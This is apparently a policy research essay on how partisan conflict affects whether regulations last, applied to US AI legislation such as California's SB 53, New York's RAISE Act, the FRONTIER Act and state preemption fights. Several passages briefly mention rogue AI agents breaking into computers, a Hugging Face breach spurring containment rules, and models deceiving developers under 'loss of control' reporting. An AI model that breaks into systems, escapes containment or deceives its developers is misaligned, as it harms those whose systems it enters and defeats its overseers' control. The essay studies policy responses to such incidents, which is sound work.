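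DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the length of the crisis. A tanker spill is over when the investigation starts, so Congress can ask what went wrong. During a pandemic, new harm keeps arriving, and legislators spend their time limiting it. Urgent needs, such as small businesses running out of cash, open several policy windows instead of one. Congress was also learning less than usual, because members were working from home and could not meet informally to trade ideas. DeLeo and colleagues expected that bigger reforms would probably follow once the pandemic receded.

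In December 2022, after more than two years of Covid-19, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and required the Senate to confirm future directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It left out a proposed independent commission like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. By then the parties had spent more than two years fighting over masks, school closures and vaccines, and an inquiry would have had to judge both sides. Congress had set up the September 11 commission under a divided government. The length of the pandemic alone does not explain the difference, but it gave the parties time to build up records they wanted to defend.

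Trump changed his position on AI about as quickly as he did on Covid-19. He went from "hoax" to promising audits in about two weeks, and in 2020 he declared a national emergency two weeks after the rally. AI incidents have also kept coming, so legislators discuss the latest break-in while older bills wait. But Covid-19 rules required everyone to stay at home or cover their faces, which turned a political opinion into something people did every day in front of their neighbours. The proposed AI rules mostly apply to a few companies. Ordinary voters would not have to do anything differently if the FRONTIER Act passed, so they would have fewer occasions to act on party loyalty. Data centres, which people can see from their homes, and age checks on chatbots are exceptions.

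### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers in Britain and the United States reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had installed, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained user data.

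The story met many of the criteria for a focusing event, including a definable group of victims and a sudden revelation, although Facebook had known for more than two years before the public did. Both parties were angry when Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, testified in April. Democrats asked mostly about privacy and Russian interference in the 2016 election. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked whether Facebook suppressed conservative opinions, and several House Republicans asked about Diamond and Silk, two pro-Trump video bloggers who said it had limited their audience.

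This division predated the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which gave each party a new occasion to raise a problem it had already defined. Conservatives had complained of censorship since May 2016, when former contractors said that Facebook kept conservative stories out of its list of trending news. Democrats' worries about false stories grew out of Trump's victory that November.

People who define the problem as misinformation want platforms to remove more posts, and people who define it as censorship want them to remove fewer. Both parties therefore attacked Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but could not agree on a replacement. Joe Biden said in January 2020 that it should be revoked, and Trump vetoed that year's defence bill partly because it left Section 230 in place. After the platforms suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021,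 Florida and Texas passed laws against removing political content. California went the other way in 2022 and required platforms to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. All three laws faced free-speech challenges in court, but their direction fits Luca and colleagues' results on guns.

Partisan conflict is also a poor explanation for Congress's failure to pass a broad privacy law, though people often cite it. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, so the parties were able to agree on what privacy meant. The dispute over censorship made technology policy more bitter, but the bill died mainly because of a disagreement largely among Democrats. California's Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, did not want it to displace their state's stronger law, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement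 was too weak. A similar dispute over preemption had delayed the oil spill law for fourteen years.

The scandal did help California pass a privacy law. A campaign to put privacy rules on the state's ballot was under way before the story broke, and Facebook stopped funding the opposition weeks afterwards. The legislature unanimously passed its own privacy law that June to keep the measure off the ballot. Federal regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and two Democratic commissioners objected that this was too lenient. Congress made only one narrow change to Section 230 in spring 2018, a law against websites that help sex traffickers, which the Senate passed 97–2. As with sexual deepfakes later, the victims were sympathetic and the law left most of the industry alone.

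The argument over bias in AI already resembles the one over social media, because the parties mean different things by "bias". The dispute over rogue agents is different, because neither party wants agents to break into computers. In 2019 Hawley proposed removing large platforms' legal protection unless they could prove their political neutrality, and no Democrat backed the proposal. By contrast, his bills on AI testing and liability each have a Democratic co-author. Neither bill has passed, and AI legislation faces the same dispute over preemption that stopped the privacy bill.

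## Does party conflict help or hinder lasting regulation?

In 2022 a national privacy bill won the support of both parties in committee but died without a vote on the House floor. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, passed with no Republican votes for its final text and is still in force. Support from both parties is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting regulation. Advocates of AI rules disagree about whether to avoid party fights, and the answer depends largely on what has happened to other laws after they passed.

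### Deadlock, reversal and distrust

Congress passes fewer major laws when different parties control Congress and the presidency. In *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* (2000), William Howell and three colleagues sorted all 17,663 public laws from that period by importance. They estimated that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent and had no real effect on less important ones. Benjamin Schneer, in Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, puts the loss at only a few landmark laws per term. The estimates are compatible, since 30 percent of a dozen laws is about four. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so any major AI bill will have lower odds of passing for at least two years.

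A party that returns to power can also reverse what its opponents did. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report safety test results and other information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Executive orders are especially easy to reverse because a new president can revoke them without anyone else's agreement.

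Party conflict can also damage trust in the experts who are supposed to inform the rules. In April 2020, 85 percent of Republicans told Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. By October 2024, after the fights over Covid-19, that figure had fallen to 66 percent, while the figure for Democrats had stayed near 90 percent. A government office that tests AI models would have trouble persuading the public if half the country thought it worked for the other party.

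### Nixon, Muskie and clean air

The best argument for party competition is the Clean Air Act of 1970. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April, and neither party was yet identified with the environment. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, had proposed national air quality standards in February. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine who was likely to run against Nixon in 1972, chaired the Senate subcommittee on pollution. In May the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's researchers published *Vanishing Air*, which accused Muskie of being soft on industry. Muskie then backed a much tougher bill that required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975. The Senate passed it 73–0, and Nixon signed it on December 31 without inviting Muskie to the ceremony.

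Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985), in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, compare Nixon and Muskie's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act sensibly end up with a result neither would have chosen. Both politicians might have preferred a moderate law that carmakers could accept. But if one offered a moderate bill and the other a strict one, the politician with the strict bill would get the credit, so each had a reason to go further.

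Carmakers missed the deadlines in the 1970 Clean Air Act, and the government postponed them several times during the 1970s, but the core of the law survived. In 1990 Congress extended it to acid rain by large majorities in both parties, and emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020. The rules on greenhouse gases, which the 1970 text did not mention, have changed with nearly every president since Obama.

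Nixon and Muskie were competing to supply the same thing, whereas on guns the parties want opposite things, and each shooting pushes their laws further apart. So competition strengthens a rule when both parties think voters want it and will reward whoever delivers it. In autumn 2026, majorities of both parties' supporters wanted more AI regulation, which meets part of this condition. But only about a fifth of Americans put AI among their top five issues, so the reward for delivering it is small. Nixon's interest also faded quickly. In 1972 he vetoed the Clean Water Act, and Congress overrode him.

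Supporters of party conflict also argue that voters can hold a party responsible only if it has taken a clear position. Australia's Labor Party attacked Robodebt in opposition, so once in government it had a strong incentive to set up a powerful inquiry. If both parties had designed the scheme together, neither would have gained much from finding out what went wrong.

### What happens to laws after they pass

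Politicians often say that laws last longer when both parties write them. During the 2009 health care debate, Senate Finance Committee chair Max Baucus called bipartisan law "more sustainable" and said its mistakes would be easier to fix. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan made the same argument for their draft AI law in June 2026, writing that such policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

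*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined how soon later Congresses amended significant laws and found that laws made by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer than those made by politically diverse ones. As Nyhan (2009) summarises the results, Congress was less likely to amend a law significantly if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when it passed, and if the House and Senate had been close in ideology. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can write a coherent law and protect it from later change, whereas a diverse coalition has to put conflicting aims into one text.

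Laws passed by larger majorities lasted longer, but a large majority can come from one party or both. A bill might get 300 House votes because one party holds 300 seats, or because 220 members of the majority party and 80 of the minority support it. Nyhan reports that Shipan reanalyzed the data, looking at the minority's votes separately, and found no evidence that they made laws last longer. The reanalysis was preliminary, so it is better evidence that minority votes help little than that they don't help at all.

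These studies also count every significant amendment as a loss of durability, even one that repairs or strengthens a law, so the 1990 additions to the Clean Air Act count against it. Baucus could therefore be right about fixing mistakes even though the statistics don't support his point about durability. Republicans did not want to help correct drafting errors in the Affordable Care Act, for example, and in 2015 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a few badly chosen words had cancelled insurance subsidies for millions of people. This matters for AI because a law on it will need frequent correction.

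Outright repeal is rarer than amendment and depends more on party. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, compiled a database of major repeals covering more than 130 years. They found that repeals rise sharply when the majority party is united and has recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, therefore treat repeal as a long contest between two parties acting as teams.

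Republicans took both chambers of Congress in 1995, after four decades in which Democrats had almost always controlled the House. The model in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* predicts that an increase of one standard deviation in the majority's ideological unity, a typical difference between majorities, roughly tripled the probability of a repeal at that point, raising it by 208 percent. Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers for the past decade, presumably because it had already repealed what it disliked.

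Even then, most attempts to repeal laws fail. In Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa explains that the party that passed a law will defend it even if it works badly, to protect its reputation and deny its rivals a victory. The defenders also have the easier job, since they need to win only one of the House, the Senate and the White House. The main puzzle in Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* is the Affordable Care Act. House and Senate Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the law over six years, then failed to repeal most of it in 2017, when they controlled both chambers and the White House.

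### Votes or beneficiaries?

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 had the broad support that Baucus wanted. It protected older Americans from very large medical bills, the House approved it 328–72, and President Reagan signed it. Sixteen months later, the House voted 360–66 to repeal it. Better-off pensioners had to pay a new surcharge at once, and many of them already had similar insurance from a former employer. The law benefited people who would later fall seriously ill, most of whom didn't yet know they would.

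The Affordable Care Act had the opposite history. By 2017 about 20 million people had gained insurance and 31 states had accepted federal money to insure more poor people. Republican governors warned their own senators against taking that money away. The repeal failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik developed this explanation in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows major reforms for years after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, a widely praised bipartisan law, removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. But it left the congressional tax committees and their lobbyists in place, and Congress soon began restoring tax breaks. The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted much better. Congress abolished the board that had set fares, and airlines bought aircraft and built hub airports assuming the old system was gone. Patashnik concludes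 that a reform lasts when it removes the institutions that could reverse it and leads people to make investments that depend on it.

Not all the evidence agrees. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared state policies that narrowly won a referendum with policies that narrowly lost. A measure that gets 51 percent is much like one that gets 49 percent, so a difference between them decades later should come from the result of the vote. Using more than 800 policies since 1900, Freitas-Groff found that a narrow win made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in place 20, 40 and 100 years later. But the data did not show that policies create their own support. The best-fitting explanation was that people stop thinking about a subject once the vote is over.

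Patashnik chose famous reforms that somebody had a strong reason to attack, while most referendum subjects are less contested, so Patashnik and the referendum research may each be right about their own cases. Inertia protects a law that nobody is paying attention to, but a law that organised opponents keep attacking needs equally organised defenders. AI companies have the money and the motive to keep paying attention, so Patashnik's cases are the closer guide. Votes from both parties seem to matter mainly before enactment, for getting past a veto or the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

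### AI rules that changed and AI rules that stayed

| Rule | Who made it | What happened next | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI (October 2023) | Biden alone | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Gone, though its 10²⁶ threshold survives in other texts |
| US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Biden's Commerce Department | New name and mission in June 2025 | Works as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
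| Colorado AI Act (May 2024) | Democratic legislature and governor | Delayed in 2025, replaced on May 14, 2026 | The original duties never took effect |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Democratic legislature and governor | No major change | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Democratic-led legislature and governor | Governor negotiated a narrower version | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
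| Executive order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Trump alone | Commerce missed a deadline to list "onerous" laws | In force, with no court ruling on its theory |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House | Trahan published a tougher outline in November | In committee |

The AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies, survived the change of president that ended Biden's order. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name and announced that regulation "under the guise of national security" would no longer limit innovators. The staff still did work the new administration cared about, including testing Chinese models. But because no statute established the institute, one cabinet member could redirect it with a press release. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would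 have established the renamed centre in law.

Party conflict is a weaker explanation for Colorado's law, because the same party held the legislature and the governorship throughout. The 2024 act required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems for it. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly expressed reservations. In 2025 the legislature delayed it until June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court, and Colorado rewrote the act before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement mostly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important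 safety and testing requirements".

The two-year gap between signing and the start date probably did much to weaken the law. Employers and technology companies could estimate their costs immediately, while no rejected job applicant had yet received an explanation and come to expect one. The federal lawsuits mattered in 2026, but by then the law had few defenders outside advocacy groups. Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which passed on a party-line vote, has done better. It put an existing insurance regulator in charge, which wrote rules for life insurers first and later extended them to other kinds of insurance.

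California's SB 53 requires less. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter one. New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with its sponsors, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. These laws may last because large developers have already written the documents the laws require, which is a small investment in Patashnik's sense.

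Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has also remained in use since his order was revoked. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use it to decide which models they cover, and people in both parties have found it convenient.

### Who gets to regulate

The fight over preemption may decide which of these state laws survive. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets them. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in force.

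The dispute over state AI laws doesn't follow party lines neatly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea a day later, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). That attempt also failed. On December 11 Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

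MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced legislators in Virginia to hold back, but that the number of state AI bills kept rising, with sponsors from both parties. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. As Broadband Breakfast notes, none of these federal measures is a statute, and a president who disagreed could withdraw the orders as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

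The argument for preemption is serious because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one strict state can in effect regulate the whole country. The White House's legislative proposal of March 2026 called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, though the proposal would have let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws. Fifty audit regimes would also cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. But the state laws on the most advanced models closely resemble one another and apply mainly to companies that can easily afford them, which weakens the argument.

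Obernolte and Trahan tried to settle the matter with a compromise draft in June that combined new federal duties for developers with a three-year ban on certain state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a commentary that Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. It considered the draft the best federal framework so far but judged that the preemption made it harmful on balance. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

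The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, kept a narrower ceiling. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as the targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. The act would leave alone general laws, rules for those who use AI, and protections for minors.

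On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that set a floor instead. According to Broadband Breakfast, more protective state laws would stand and the federal law would override weaker ones. That raises the question of who decides which law is more protective, since a state law that requires faster incident reports but no audits could be stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

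### Should advocates stay out of party politics?

Some people who worry about AI want to keep safety out of party politics for as long as possible. They argue that each party will govern sooner or later, and that one that defines itself against safety rules will eventually repeal them. They recommend technical language, expert panels with members from both parties, and some distance from the dispute over bias. Their favourite precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, which the US Senate approved by 83 votes to 0. However, chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell, so the treaty cost them less than they had feared, whereas AI companies have no ready substitute for more powerful models.

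Stix and Maas offer a more developed version of the cooperative approach, though they write about experts rather than parties. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people settle on a practical rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Scientists and strategists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s had different backgrounds but agreed on concrete goals, and their work helped produce the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Stix and Maas urge AI researchers to cooperate soon, before interests and public opinion harden.

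This sounds uncomfortably like the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff warn about. In both cases people agree on a rule for different reasons, but in a pseudo-consensus they also disagree about the next step. The opponents of missile defence all wanted fewer missile defences, whereas a Democrat who votes for transparency as a foundation for further regulation and a Republican who votes for it as a limit on regulation want opposite things from the same text.

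The Obernolte–Trahan bargain looks like a pseudo-consensus by this test. Obernolte wanted national uniformity, and Trahan wanted enforceable safety rules. Each could support the July bill, but after the election Trahan moved to replace the ceiling, which was a large part of what the bill offered Republicans. Preemption makes such a bargain riskier for safety advocates than an ordinary weak law, which leaves states free to do more. A weak disclosure rule with a ceiling could last for decades through inertia while blocking stronger state rules.

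Other advocates think consensus achieves little without urgency. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA do not yet have to check whether a customer is ordering a dangerous virus. A bill to require this check had industry support and hardly any opponents, but still spent more than seven months in committee in 2026. These advocates would rather draw public attention to the incidents that best support their proposals, especially those whose effects ordinary people can feel, and accept whichever party takes up the cause.

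The state record gives some support to the view that a party sponsor helps regulation, since Democratic governments passed the laws in California and New York that now bind AI companies or soon will. But a party sponsor can also provoke opposition from the other party. Frances Lee's research on Senate votes and Merkley and Stecula's climate research both suggest that prominent Democratic leadership would reduce Republican support, even for rules that Republican voters currently like.

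Until January 2029, a federal bill with only Democratic support could not survive Trump's veto, so advocates need Republicans in Congress. They have much more freedom in the states. They can work with Democrats alone in Sacramento or Albany while seeking support from both parties in Washington, provided they don't give up the state laws to get a federal one. But Republicans may lose interest in a federal law that doesn't create uniform rules across the states.

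### What to prepare before the next incident

The most obvious way to prepare for an incident is to draft a bill beforehand, as the *Exxon Valdez* law showed, but the incident may expose a gap in the draft. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The committee did not approve the bill. Governments can also prepare by seeking expert advice. After his 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report, so the legislature had an expert basis for the law before anyone needed it in a hurry.

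Drafters can also decide in advance how a rule will keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law, which might take years during a deadlock. Letting the official move the threshold in both directions, with stated reasons and a chance to appeal, would take little effort to add now and would be much harder to win after the parties had taken sides.

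The bill's drafters gave more thought to who would defend it. The very largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed verification organisations. Those firms would have a commercial interest in keeping the law, much as the airlines had in keeping deregulation. But the companies they audit would pay them, so they might defend the audit requirement without defending rigorous audits. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because the bill would have Congress's own auditors report every year on how independent the market is.

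An investigative body is hard to set up quickly after an incident. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to a major American air crash within hours. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. No more than three of its five members may belong to one party. The commission on the September 11 attacks, which had to be created afterward, started too late to inform the main laws passed in response. A standing board for AI could publish a factual account while politicians were still choosing their explanations. Politics could still affect it, as when Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the transportation board in 2025.

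Such a board could investigate only the incidents it heard about. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any "loss of control". It makes an exception for designed evaluations, but this seems to apply only when a model deceives its developer. Developers would therefore probably have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act might exempt it as a test. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, so officials from both parties could see them.

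Some advocates prefer a confidential system modelled on aviation, where pilots and controllers report near misses to NASA, and the regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. AI companies would probably disclose more on those terms. NASA removes names from the reports before publishing them, so other airlines can learn from a mistake without knowing whose it was. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which one a report was about.
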